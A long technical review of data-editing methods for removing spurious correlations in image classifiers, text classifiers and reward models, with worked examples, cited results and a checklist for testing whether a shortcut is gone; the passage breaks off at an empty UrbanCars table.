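Each background now appears behind equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds, so the background alone does not predict the type of bird. But every generated image with a land background shows a waterbird. The reversing rule from the 1,000-image example predicts the bird that matches the background in real images and the opposite bird in generated ones. Here it is right 81% of the time without using the birds.

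### Adding images can't remove the dependence

*From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) proves that, whatever synthetic images an editor adds, the spurious feature and the image's source together still carry information about the label. Formally, *P*(*Y* | *B*, *G*) ≠ *P*(*Y*), where *Y* is the label, *B* is the spurious feature and *G* is the source, real or synthetic. The theorem covers real data in which one value of *B* is more common in one class and another value is more common in another class.

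A short version of the proof uses only the real images. Suppose one class has *M* real examples with the first value of the spurious feature and *N* with the second, and the other class has *M*′ and *N*′. If the label did not depend on the pair, the ratio between the classes would be the same for both values, so *MN*′ would equal *NM*′. But because of the correlation, *M* > *N* and *N*′ > *M*′, so *MN*′ is larger than *NM*′. Adding synthetic images does not change these four numbers, so the label still depends on the pair.

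In Waterbirds, the real images with land show 56 waterbirds and 3,498 landbirds, and the real images with water show 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds. Adding generated images doesn't change these counts, so a classifier that can tell which images are real can still use the correlation between background and bird type in them. The theorem doesn't establish how strong the remaining dependence is, or whether a network will learn it.

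It also matters only if the classifier can distinguish between the sources. Otherwise, the classifier treats the sources as one combined dataset, which an editor can balance.

The theorem also assumes that the editor keeps all the real images. Cutting each real group in Waterbirds to 56 images would let the editor add any balanced synthetic set without creating a dependence, but it would discard 4,571 of the 4,795 photographs.

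Putting every image through the same generator and discarding the originals leaves only one source, so the theorem no longer applies. The generator's traces can still be uneven, because turning a lake into a forest changes more of a picture than redrawing the lake. The classifier also trains on no unedited photographs, although it has to work on them later.

### A hidden dependence in the racket example

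In the 200-image racket example, Plumb and colleagues' method SPIRE adds 160 edited images. Half of them contain a racket, so signs of editing alone don't predict the label, but all 160 fall in Just Main or Just Spurious:

| | Original, person | Original, no person | Edited, person | Edited, no person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racket | 90 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| No racket | 10 | 90 | 80 | 0 |

No edited image with a person contains a racket. A classifier that predicts a racket when a person is present in the original images, and when a person is absent in the edited ones, gets 340 of 360 right, or 94%. Predicting a racket whenever a person was present got 90% before the editing, so a network that can detect the edits can keep using the person as a shortcut without losing accuracy.

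SPIRE still improved results on unedited photographs, so its classifiers can't have relied on this rule alone. One reason may be that Plumb and colleagues retrained only the final layer of the COCO classifier, which had worked better in their controlled experiments. A final layer computes a weighted sum of features, and no weighted sum of "person" and "edited" can reproduce a rule that reverses for edited images. Unless an earlier layer already combines those two features, a final layer using only them can classify at most 260 of the 360 images correctly, or 72%.

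An editor could also remove the dependence by replacing 80 of the 90 images in Both, and 80 of the 90 in Neither, with harmlessly edited copies. Each copy would have either a grey box over empty background or a pasted object that is neither a person nor a racket. Every split then has 80 edited images and 10 unedited ones, and the pair no longer predicts the label. This avoids the theorem's result because it removes 160 originals from the dataset, but it leaves only 40 unedited photographs. The boxes should have similar shapes in every split, since a person-shaped box would otherwise suggest a racket.

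### Training on synthetic and real images in turn

Qraitem and colleagues keep all the real images but never show them to the classifier alongside synthetic ones:

1. Generate the same number of images for every group with Stable Diffusion, using prompts that name both the class and the spurious feature.
2. Train a classifier on the generated images alone.
3. Fine-tune it on the real images alone, with ordinary training or a method such as GroupDRO.

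Within each stage, every image comes from the same source, so the classifier can't use the source as a cue for when to follow the spurious feature and when to reverse it.

They tested this on three datasets. In CelebA-HQ, the task is to recognise smiling and the spurious feature is gender. In UTKFace, another face dataset, the task is to recognise gender and the spurious feature is age. SpuCo Animals has big and small dogs, indoors or outdoors, and landbirds and waterbirds, on land or water. The majority group made up 90% to 99.9% of each class in the face datasets and 95% to 99.9% in SpuCo Animals.

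The table gives worst-group accuracy at 99.9%. "Topped up" means filling the small groups with generated images, as in the Waterbirds example. "Balanced set added" means adding equal numbers of generated images to every group. DFR refits only the last layer on balanced data.

| Dataset and training | Real images only | Topped up | Balanced set added | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, ordinary | 5.9 | 33.0 | 23.2 | 42.9 |
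| CelebA-HQ, ordinary | 37.6 | 51.3 | 57.3 | 77.1 |
| SpuCo Animals, ordinary | 3.7 | 54.7 | 39.9 | 74.9 |
| UTKFace, DFR | 35.2 | 45.8 | 46.8 | 55.3 |
| CelebA-HQ, DFR | 57.6 | 64.5 | 72.3 | 85.1 |
| SpuCo Animals, DFR | 53.7 | 69.8 | 67.7 | 75.4 |

With ordinary training, the two-stage method beat the better way of mixing by 10 to 20 points. It stayed ahead on both face datasets when Qraitem and colleagues generated up to six times as many images as the dataset contained. But mixing also did much better than using no generated images, so whatever the classifiers learned from the traces did not cancel the benefit.

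The advantage largely disappears when the correlation is weaker. At 95% and 97%, generated images made no meaningful difference to GroupDRO or DFR, however Qraitem and colleagues used them. At 95%, showing the model the rare real images more often matched or beat every method that used generated ones. The standard Waterbirds dataset has a 95% correlation, so this is a common case.

The prompts also matter. On CelebA-HQ, averaged over all correlation strengths, worst-group accuracy was 82.3% when the prompts named the person's gender and 77.6% when they didn't, probably because Stable Diffusion's own images of smiling people are unbalanced.

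### How the second stage can bring the shortcut back

The real images in the second stage still have the original correlation, and Qraitem and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may relearn it. Their settings suggest they had to limit this stage carefully. For UTKFace, they list second-stage learning rates as low as 10⁻⁹, which would barely change the network, while the lowest rate for the mixed methods was 10⁻⁷.

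In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reran the method and got much weaker results. Its worst-group accuracy was lower than that of ordinary training on both UTKFace (67.4% versus 74.3%) and a version of CelebA with a 99.9% correlation (22.8% versus 31.7%).

They then froze the network after the first stage and fitted only its last layer to the real images. With the same version of Stable Diffusion, this raised the CelebA result to 77.1%. They also added a training objective that pulls images of the same class together, so freezing the network may not explain the whole improvement. On UTKFace without the extreme correlation, their version did even worse, at 62.0%.

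Tuning the generator to each group helped more on some datasets. On standard Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 74.6% with untuned Stable Diffusion to 89.3%, slightly below GroupDRO's 91.4%. With a 99.9% correlation, the tuned generator reached 82.4%, compared with 23.5% for GroupDRO.

### Other reasons why mixing does worse

The gap between mixing and two-stage training doesn't prove that classifiers use edit traces. Qraitem and colleagues' most direct evidence that they do is a set of saliency maps in which classifiers trained on mixed data focus on generation errors, such as a dog's foot with three toes. The maps show a few selected images, and saliency maps can highlight features that a classifier doesn't use.

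Another of their experiments is evidence against edit traces as the cause of the gap between the two-stage method and the added balanced set. They damaged the generated UTKFace images with pixelation, blur and noise, which should make them easier to tell from real ones and so widen the gap if edit traces caused it. Averaged over five correlation strengths, worst-group accuracy fell from 56.2% to 50.6% for the two-stage method and from 40.2% to 32.9% for the added balanced set. The gap grew by less than 2 points, well within the variation they report. The classifiers may already have been able to recognise almost every generated image, or the gap may have another cause.

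A likely explanation is that generated images are a poor match for real ones. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise COVID-19 in chest CT scans. They generated 40,000 images, with equal numbers for every combination of sex, age group and diagnosis. They scored the classifiers by the correlation between predictions and true labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

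A classifier trained on these synthetic images together with 500 real ones scored 0.157 in the worst of ten sex and age groups. Another, trained first on the synthetic images and then on 585 real ones, scored 0.524. The combination of spurious feature and image source can't explain much of this difference, because sex and age were not predictive in the synthetic images and only about 1% of the mixed training set was real. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower score to the 80-to-1 ratio of synthetic to real images, which they say gave the real images too little influence to correct the generator's errors.

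Mixing real and synthetic images worked better when there were more real ones. With 40,000 of each, the worst group scored 0.31, compared with 0.172 when training on all 58,499 real images alone. The two-stage result also depended on more than 585 real images, since the generator had been trained on another 62,829.

Mixing can work, as Luo and colleagues' gains with targeted images show. But if a classifier does badly after mixing, the cause may be poor images, edit traces or both.

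### Putting the traces in every class

Anyone training on original and edited images together can try to make the editing traces uninformative about class. This requires at least editing each class at the same rate. *Data Factory with Minimal Human Effort Using VLMs* (2025) describes a simple way to do this: choose training images uniformly at random, then swap each one for a generated variant with a fixed probability. Whether an image is generated then does not predict its class by itself. It can still do so in combination with the spurious feature if the edits reverse that feature, as in the racket example.

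Many datasets fail even the simpler condition. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (Garcia, Mourão and colleagues, 2026) inpainted healthy tissue over lesions in 1,410 mammograms and added the results to the training set, all labelled healthy. A radiologist who did not know which images were edited rated 70 of them slightly less realistic than 30 real ones. Other radiologists tended to give lower ratings when the inpainted area was larger. A network can probably detect any signs of editing that a radiologist can, and it could use them to label these images healthy without learning what a lesion looks like.

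The training still helped a little, raising the share of abnormal mammograms that four classifiers detected by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points at a fixed specificity of 80%. Garcia and colleagues did not test whether a network could recognise the edits, so nobody knows whether the traces limited the gain. They could also inpaint healthy regions of abnormal mammograms, without changing the lesions or labels, so that both classes contained inpainted tissue.

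Nauta and colleagues suggested the same remedy for skin photographs, where they had found little sign that the inpainting affected predictions. The random regions need to match the real edits in size, position and surroundings. Inpainting a bare patch of skin near the edge of a photograph won't reproduce the trace left by removing a ruler that touches a lesion.

Another approach is to generate the whole scene so that no edited part stands out. *LGCount* (D'Alessandro, Mahdavi-Amiri and Hamarneh, 2026) teaches a program to count only the kind of object a user names, which requires training images with two kinds of object. Joining two photographs leaves a visible seam, which the program could use to find where one kind ends. *LGCount* instead generates a scene, uses a second model to replace the objects with another kind, and joins half of each version. The lighting, background and arrangement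 match across the join, but the half with the replaced objects has been through an extra model, so the two halves may still differ in ways that people can't see.

Changing the training method can also help. An editor can use GroupDRO and treat each combination of group and source as a separate group, but Qraitem and colleagues point out that this doubles the number of groups and makes training harder. In the racket example, two of the edited groups would also be empty. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) uses information about how the synthetic images were made to guide which pixels a network responds to.

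### Why edited test images can hide the problem

Joint training sometimes appears to remove a shortcut almost completely. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) studied classifiers that used the direction of an X-ray to predict fluid around the lungs. It measured reliance on the shortcut by the rate at which predictions changed. Under the strongest correlation, adding copies with the direction changed cut this rate from 0.593 to 0.115. Showing rare combinations more often was much less effective.

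This kind of test can be misleading if it uses the same generator as the training. Suppose a classifier predicts from the direction in real X-rays and applies the opposite rule to generated ones. When the generator changes the direction of a real X-ray, the image also goes from real to generated, and the two changes cancel. The prediction stays the same, so the classifier looks perfectly robust even though it relies entirely on the direction. Testing it on real X-rays with the less common combination would reveal this reliance.

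A separate control can show whether a network responds to the editing itself. *HiMix* (2026) trains a detector of fake images partly on blends of real and fake ones, labeled "fake", so the detector might learn to spot blending. Blending real images with each other, as a control, raised the share mistaken for fakes only from 1.13% to 1.41%, so the detector probably made little use of the blending. An editor who removes rulers could run a similar check by inpainting plain skin in unused photographs and counting how many diagnoses change.

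### Whether newer generators leave weaker traces

There is little direct evidence that edit traces are fading as generators improve. *HiMix* reports that a detector from 2020 averaged 53.3% accuracy across eight image generators, barely better than guessing, and scored 50.1% on images from Midjourney. A detector from 2023 averaged 61.8%.

These results show that detectors often miss the traces of unfamiliar generators, but the traces may still be there. A classifier trained on edited images has an easier task, because its training set contains many examples from the one generator it needs to recognise. To check whether a generator leaves usable traces, researchers can train a network to separate edited from unedited images within a single group, such as waterbirds on land, and test it on new images.

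### When the inpainting model takes a shortcut

The software that makes the edits can itself learn a shortcut, as with the tumour-drawing diffusion models described in *PCaPaint*. During training, such a model receives a prostate scan that contains a real tumour and is partly hidden by random noise. It also receives a "healthy" copy in which a flat colour covers the tumour, and a mask showing where the tumour was. Its task is to predict the added noise.

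If *x* is the real scan and *ε* the noise, the noisy scan is *ax* + *sε*, where *a* and *s* depend on the noise level. The model can cheat by assuming that the clean scan is the healthy copy *h*. Its estimate of the noise is then:

(*ax* + *sε* − *ah*)/*s* = *ε* + (*a*/*s*)(*x* − *h*)

The two scans are identical outside the tumour, so the estimate is exactly right there. A small tumour adds little to the average error, so training does very little to teach the model what tumours look like. After 200,000 training steps, an earlier system called DiffTumor still reproduced the healthy copy, including the flat patch.

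Filling the hole with noise increases the penalty for copying, because the fill varies unpredictably around the flat colour. If the noise has variance *σ*² and the hole contains *n* points, the expected penalty rises by *κσ*²*n*, where *κ* is the average of (*a*/*s*)² over the noise levels. The penalty doesn't guarantee that training will avoid the shortcut, so *PCaPaint* also gives much more weight to errors inside the tumour.

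On one common type of scan, adding the noise fill to DiffTumor raised the similarity between generated and real tumours from 12.4 to 16.3 decibels. The full method, which also compresses the scans differently, raised it to 20.4. On another type, the noise fill alone raised it only from 15.6 to 16.2.

Better synthetic tumours did little to help a program outline real tumours. A program trained on real scans alone scored 0.47 for overlap with the true outlines, where 1 is a perfect match. Adding DiffTumor's scans left the score unchanged, and adding *PCaPaint*'s raised it to 0.48.

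## Counterfactual text and preference pairs

Text datasets can also contain shortcuts. If the word "horror" appears mostly in negative film reviews, a classifier can learn to treat every review of a horror film as negative. An editor has to remove this shortcut by rewriting sentences, because a review has no region to paint over.

### Reviews rewritten by people

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of 2,440 film reviews. The workers had to edit each review so that the opposite label applied, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Some swapped adjectives or added sarcasm, and one raised a rating from 3 stars to 8. Each revision took about five minutes and cost $0.65.

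Counterfactual text edits change the relevant feature and therefore the label, like replacing a gull with a woodpecker in a photo of a lake. For example, a negative review of a horror film is rewritten as a positive one, and the model trains on both, so "horror" ends up about equally common in both classes. This works even if nobody knew beforehand that the word was a shortcut.

The table shows accuracy for a linear classifier that uses word frequencies and for BERT, a pretrained language model.

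| Training reviews | Linear, original reviews | Linear, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revisions | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The linear classifier trained on originals did no better than chance on revisions, and doubling the number of originals barely helped. BERT's accuracy fell much less, perhaps because its pretraining included text in which the shortcuts didn't hold. Training on both kinds of review lowered accuracy on original reviews by less than 2 points compared with training on the same number of originals.

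Models trained on the combined set have an advantage on the revised test reviews, because the same editing process produced the revisions in both sets. BERT could also tell revisions from originals 77.3% of the time, so a classifier could in principle predict the label from genre in originals and reverse that prediction in revisions. Reviews and posts that nobody had edited are a fairer test. With the training set fixed at 3,400 reviews, replacing half the originals with revisions raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

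### Swapping words for their opposites

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, automate the editing:

1. Train a linear classifier and list the words with the largest weights.
2. For each word, search for two sentences with opposite labels that are nearly identical apart from one listed word in each, such as "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book". If the best match is close enough, treat the word as relevant.
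3. Replace the relevant words in each training example with antonyms from a dictionary, and reverse the label.
4. Train a new classifier on the original and edited examples.

In the Kindle book reviews, "free" was common in negative reviews. The software turned "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" into a positive example by changing "boring" to "interesting". Edits like this shrank the classifier's weight on "free" from −1.41 to −0.92. The weight didn't reach zero, probably in part because the software can edit only examples that contain a word on its list.

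For full-length film reviews, accuracy on the human-written revisions rose from 61.5% to 74.4% with automatically chosen words. It reached 85.7% with 282 words chosen by people, close to the 86.9% from training on human-written revisions. But accuracy on the original reviews fell from 81.6% to 74.2% with the automatically chosen words and to 77.3% with the words people chose.

Wang and Culotta attribute this loss to the classifier's reduced use of shortcuts, which still work on the original test reviews. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on human-written revisions left accuracy on the original reviews at 81.8%. Clumsy substitutions probably caused some of the loss. Five of the 32 automatically chosen words were also irrelevant to sentiment.

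### When the edits cover too few features

The main criticism of counterfactual text is that it can make a classifier neglect relevant features that nobody edited. Joshi and He (2021) illustrate this in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

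Suppose the first sentence is "Two children are eating pizza." "The two children are eating something" follows from it, and an annotator can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Because "two" stays the same while the label changes, it looks as irrelevant as a spurious feature. A classifier trained on such pairs may then fail to detect the contradiction when "two" is changed to "three" instead.

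Joshi and He analyse this in a linear model where each feature has opposite average values in the two classes. An ideal edit moves every relevant feature to the other class's average and leaves the spurious features unchanged. The spurious features then get zero weight, because they don't correlate with the label across the originals and edited copies combined. But any relevant feature that the edits miss also gets zero weight.

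Incomplete edits can therefore be worse than none. In a case where the relevant and spurious features are equally strong, Joshi and He state that editing increases the error if the edits cover less than about 77% of the relevant features' squared strength. Their stated assumptions seem to imply a threshold of 50% instead. If the edits cover a share *a*, the expected squared difference from an ideal classifier is (1 − *a*)/(2 + 2*a*), which exceeds the 1/6 expected without edits when *a* is below 0.5.

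They then trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on sets of 1,400 sentence pairs. In each set, either all the pairs were ordinary or half were copies made with one type of edit. The table shows accuracy on test examples made with three types of edit.

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
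| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 |

Training on examples edited by replacing or inserting words improved accuracy on the same type of edit and reduced it on the others. Training on replacements of whole phrases, a broader category, reduced accuracy less. A second dataset, of yes-or-no questions about a passage, fits the theory less well, because training on word replacements improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested. Edited examples made up only about 7% of that training set, which may have left enough ordinary examples for the model to learn the other features.

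With the number of training examples fixed, accuracy on a different inference dataset rose as the edits covered more types. But even with the full mix of edits, RoBERTa scored 70.0% on that dataset, compared with 73.8% when trained on the same number of ordinary examples.

The crowd workers' edits also strengthened an existing shortcut by making sentences with "no" or "not" even more likely to be contradictions. On sentences that contained a negation but weren't contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

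*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports a similar result for natural language inference. Training on edited examples gave no advantage over training on a similar number of ordinary ones, and sometimes made models less robust. If both take workers the same time to write, there is little reason to pay for edits. The evidence is better for sentiment, where revised reviews beat an equal number of originals on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp data. Reversing a long review also usually takes several changes, while a short sentence can be reversed by changing one word.

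*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer et al., 2022) allows larger and more varied edits. For sentiment, its generated reviews outperformed human-written revisions in some settings.

### Shortcuts in reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores, so a shortcut in the reward model affects the language model too. The reward model learns from preference pairs, each with a prompt and two answers, one marked as better. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that answer A beats answer B is *σ*(*r*_A − *r*_B), where *r*_A and *r*_B are the answers' scores and *σ* is the logistic function, so equal scores give a probability of 50%.

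Length is a common spurious feature. In the 700,000 preference pairs used in *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the better answer was longer about 60% of the time, so a reward model could get about 60% of the pairs right by always picking the longer answer.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite answers to be longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list. Reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of the resulting pairs, and on more than half of those testing jargon or vagueness. They differed least on lists, which people also tended to prefer, so a preference for lists is not always a shortcut.

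### One answer, two edits

Suppose the prompt asks why bread rises. An editor can make two new pairs from one good answer:

| Version | Answer | Label when paired with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and releases carbon dioxide, which forms bubbles. | – |
| Quality changed, style kept | Yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and releases oxygen, which forms bubbles. | Original wins |
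| Style changed, quality kept | Great question! (1) Yeast feeds on sugar in the dough. (2) It releases carbon dioxide. (3) The gas forms bubbles. | Tie |

For the first pair, the training loss is −log *σ*(*d*), where *d* is the original's score minus the other answer's. This loss falls as *d* grows. For the tie, the loss is −½[log *σ*(*d*) + log *σ*(−*d*)], which is lowest when the two scores are equal.

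A reward model that responds only to flattery and lists gives the original answer and the oxygen answer the same score, for a loss of 0.69. If it scores the list answer 2 points above the original, the pair labelled as a tie adds 1.13, for a total of 1.82. A model that responds only to accuracy might score the original 2 points above the oxygen answer and level with the list answer. Its losses are then 0.13 and 0.69, for a total of 0.82, so training favours it.

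### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Liu and colleagues create new pairs without rewriting anything. Their method, RRM, takes answers from other prompts and labels the pairs by two rules:

- An answer written for the prompt beats one written for a different prompt.
- Two answers written for different prompts tie.

For a question about bread, a short answer about bread beats a long, neatly formatted answer about tax returns. Features that were common among winning answers, including any that nobody has identified, now also appear among losing ones. The method produces 14 new pairs for each original. Liu and colleagues checked a random half of the new pairs and kept those that an ordinary reward model got clearly wrong or was unsure about, which brought the training set to 2.4 million pairs.

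Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose by 14 points on difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. A language model trained with RRM's scores wrote answers averaging 1,723 characters, compared with 2,416 for one trained with the ordinary reward model. Its win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for length, was 52.5%, compared with 33.5% for the other model. Leaving out the ties lowered the win rate only to 51.7%, so most of the benefit came from the first rule.

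*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found RRM's pairs effective, but these pairs mainly train the reward model to recognise whether an answer is on topic. The answer that says yeast releases oxygen is on topic, so none of RRM's new pairs penalises the mistake.

### Rewriting answers to change their quality

Crome (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*) adds counterfactual preference pairs to a reward model's training data. A language model lists what makes an answer to the prompt good, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites good answers to make them worse in one respect, and poor answers to make them better. In each pair, the better version is the preferred answer.

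Crome creates most of its tied pairs without rewriting style. It takes two existing answers, which can include rewritten ones, and pairs them with an unrelated question. Neither answers the question, so differences in length or tone should not affect the score.

The table gives RewardBench accuracy for reward models based on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, which compare two answers directly.

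| Training | Average | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

With Bradley–Terry scoring, Crome's average lead over RRM shrank to 2.0 points, and it did worse on difficult chat. Crome also used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the edits, while RRM used no outside model. When the smaller Gemma 3 27B wrote the edits instead, Crome still led RRM by 2.6 points in direct comparisons.

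Srivastava and colleagues also tested ties like the bread example, in which a language model changes an answer's style while trying to keep its quality. Every version with ties outperformed training on the quality edits alone. Ties made with unrelated questions had the best average on RewardBench. Ties made by rewriting the losing answer to match the winner's quality did best on reWordBench, which changes the wording of test examples without changing their meaning.

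### Why rewriting is harder than repainting

A language model that rewrites an answer can change any part of it, whereas an image editor can restore every pixel outside a mask. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos when told to change only the sentiment. Comparing such a rewrite with the original would measure the effect of the typos as well as that of the sentiment.

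Their solution is to rewrite each text twice. To study sentiment, for example, they turn a positive review into a negative one, turn that back into a positive one, and compare the two rewrites. Both rewrites have the rewriter's spelling and style. The unwanted changes cancel out on average if they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score is independent of the sentiment.

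The rewriter's style can also become correlated with the label. Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting for their tests, but not for the training pairs they made to correct the reward models. For those pairs, GPT-4o added a feature such as jargon to the losing answer and left the winning answer unedited, so signs of its rewriting always appeared in the losing answer. Crome is less prone to this problem because its rewritten answers can win, lose or tie. In the bread example, an editor could have the same model rewrite the original answer too, without changing its content.

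One-sided labels can also overcorrect. The training pairs reduced the reward models' disagreement with human judges from 39.4% to 32.5% overall, with large improvements for jargon and vagueness. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not favoured either feature more than people did, so training them to penalise it moved them further from human preferences.

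Labeling a style-edited pair a tie avoids pushing the model in the opposite direction, but the label can still be wrong. For example, a numbered list may make instructions easier to follow, so that the style edit also improves the answer. Edits meant to change quality can likewise change style, since a clearer explanation is often longer.

### Alternatives from 2026

Several newer methods use counterfactual pairs without adding them to the training set. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses simple rules to alter the formatting, wordiness or tone of the winning answer. During training, it measures how much each alteration changes the reward model's preference and gives less weight to pairs where the change is large. A 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 69.0% to 73.1% on RM-Bench, and from 41.3% to 50.0% on the benchmark's hardest questions.

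Fixing the weights before training gave an overall accuracy of 66.4%, lower than ordinary training. At that stage, the reward model hadn't learned the shortcuts that the alterations were meant to reveal. This is evidence against choosing weights in advance, but the experiment didn't test adding fixed pairs.

*HARVE* (2026) changes a finished reward model instead. It uses a small set of matched good and deceptive answers to find the directions in the model's internal values that correspond to shortcuts, then removes them from the final scoring layer. Across eight reward models, it outperformed the fine-tuning methods it was compared with. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also targets length and style through the model's internal representation. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) trains with a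 measure of how well each answer matches its prompt, which raised a 9-billion-parameter model's RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%.

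## Testing whether the shortcut is gone

A retrained classifier can have a high average score and still use the shortcut. The tests below are for an editor who has removed rulers from skin photographs, but they apply to other shortcuts too:

1. Measure accuracy in each group on unedited images, because an average hides rare groups such as benign lesions with rulers.
2. Remove rulers from some test photographs and add them to others, then compare each photograph with its edited copy. A low score in one group may only mean that its lesions are harder to diagnose, but both images in a pair show the same lesion.
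3. Apply the same edit where it should not matter, for example by inpainting a ruler-sized strip of bare skin. If this changes predictions just as often, the classifier is responding to the editing.
4. Train a second classifier to separate edited from real images within a single group. If it succeeds on new photographs, the edits leave traces that the main classifier could use too.
5. Test on images from another source, such as a different hospital, to look for shortcuts that nobody has named.
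6. Repeat the whole process, including the editing, because a single good result may be luck.

### Why small groups mislead

Chiu, Chen and Ma labelled CIFAR-10 test images by background colour in *Better May Not Be Fairer*. A standard network got more than 90% of the images right, but its accuracy on birds, deer and aeroplanes was much lower for some colours. Standard augmentation and pretraining on ImageNet didn't remove these differences. Some may be due to chance, since CIFAR-10 has only 1,000 test images per class, split across eight colour categories.

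If a classifier gets a share *p* of *n* test images right, the 95% interval for its true accuracy is roughly:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

At 80% accuracy, 30 images give an interval of about ±14 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 94%. With 500 images, the interval shrinks to about ±3.5 points. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. It gives no uncertainty for 30 right answers out of 30, whereas an exact calculation gives a range of 88% to 100%. Worst-group accuracy also tends to be underestimated, because it is the lowest of several noisy scores.

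Small validation groups also make it hard to choose settings. Delzer and Bender had two validation images in each of the smallest groups, so accuracy in those groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. On the smiling faces, GroupDRO reached 4.8% worst-group accuracy with correct group labels and 40.8% with partly wrong ones. Wrong labels should not improve accuracy, and Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to the tiny validation groups.

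If a reviewer checks 50 randomly chosen edits by eye and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8%. Ruling out a rate above 3% takes about 100 edits with no mistakes. Errors at about the 5% level can matter. In a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts, Alavi edited only the background, except in 5% of the edits, which deliberately changed the bird but not its label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

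### Getting reliable answers from edited pairs

The pairs should test both adding and removing the shortcut, since the skin classifier that barely reacted when coloured patches were removed still missed half the cancers when a patch was added. The test should measure how much the classifier's score changes as well as whether its answer changes. If eight shortcuts each add 1 to the score for "cat", reversing one lowers the total from 8 to 6, and the answer is still "cat". When Alavi planted eight shortcuts in photographs of cats and dogs, counting changed answers revealed none in three of five runs, while measuring the scores revealed all eight.

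For a background, a suitable harmless edit is to replace one lake with another. Alavi first compared suspected shortcuts with simple pixel changes, and the test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 harmless edits. When Alavi instead compared them with harmless edits of the same type, the test wrongly flagged none and still found every shortcut from the first round. However, Alavi added this control only after seeing the first results.

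An unchanged prediction is informative only if the edit changed the spurious feature. In Alavi's experiments with generated edits, only 14–43% of those that passed the automatic checks changed the type of background. A separate detector or a person should confirm that the feature has changed.

When training a classifier to recognise edits, researchers should keep the original and edited versions of each photograph together, in either the training set or the test set. Harmless edits are a better test than this classifier of whether the main classifier responds to traces of editing.

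Images from another source can reveal shortcuts that all these tests miss. With Delzer and Bender's tissue slides, for example, a classifier can rely on the pink or purple tint of each hospital's images, and a test on slides from the same two hospitals may not reveal this. Slides from a third hospital might, although a drop in accuracy there could also come from different patients or equipment.

Repeating only the final training run understates the uncertainty. When Alavi repeated the shortcut search, the editing and the training three times on a car dataset, worst-group accuracy ranged from 64.8% to 76.8%.

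### UrbanCars and the Whac-A-Mole problem

Li, Evtimov and colleagues built that dataset, UrbanCars, for *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) to test whether suppressing one shortcut makes a classifier rely more on another. Each image shows a car pasted onto a street or country scene, with another object to its right. The classifier must separate "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans.

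The background and the object beside the car are both spurious features. Urban cars usually appear in places such as alleys, beside objects such as fire hydrants, while country cars usually appear in places such as forest roads, beside animals such as cows. Each feature matches the car in 95% of training images, independently of the other, so both match in 90.25% of the images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or about 20 of the 8,000.

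The table shows how many points each method's accuracy drops from its level on the training distribution when one or both features don't match the car. Negative values mean that accuracy rose.

| Training method | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
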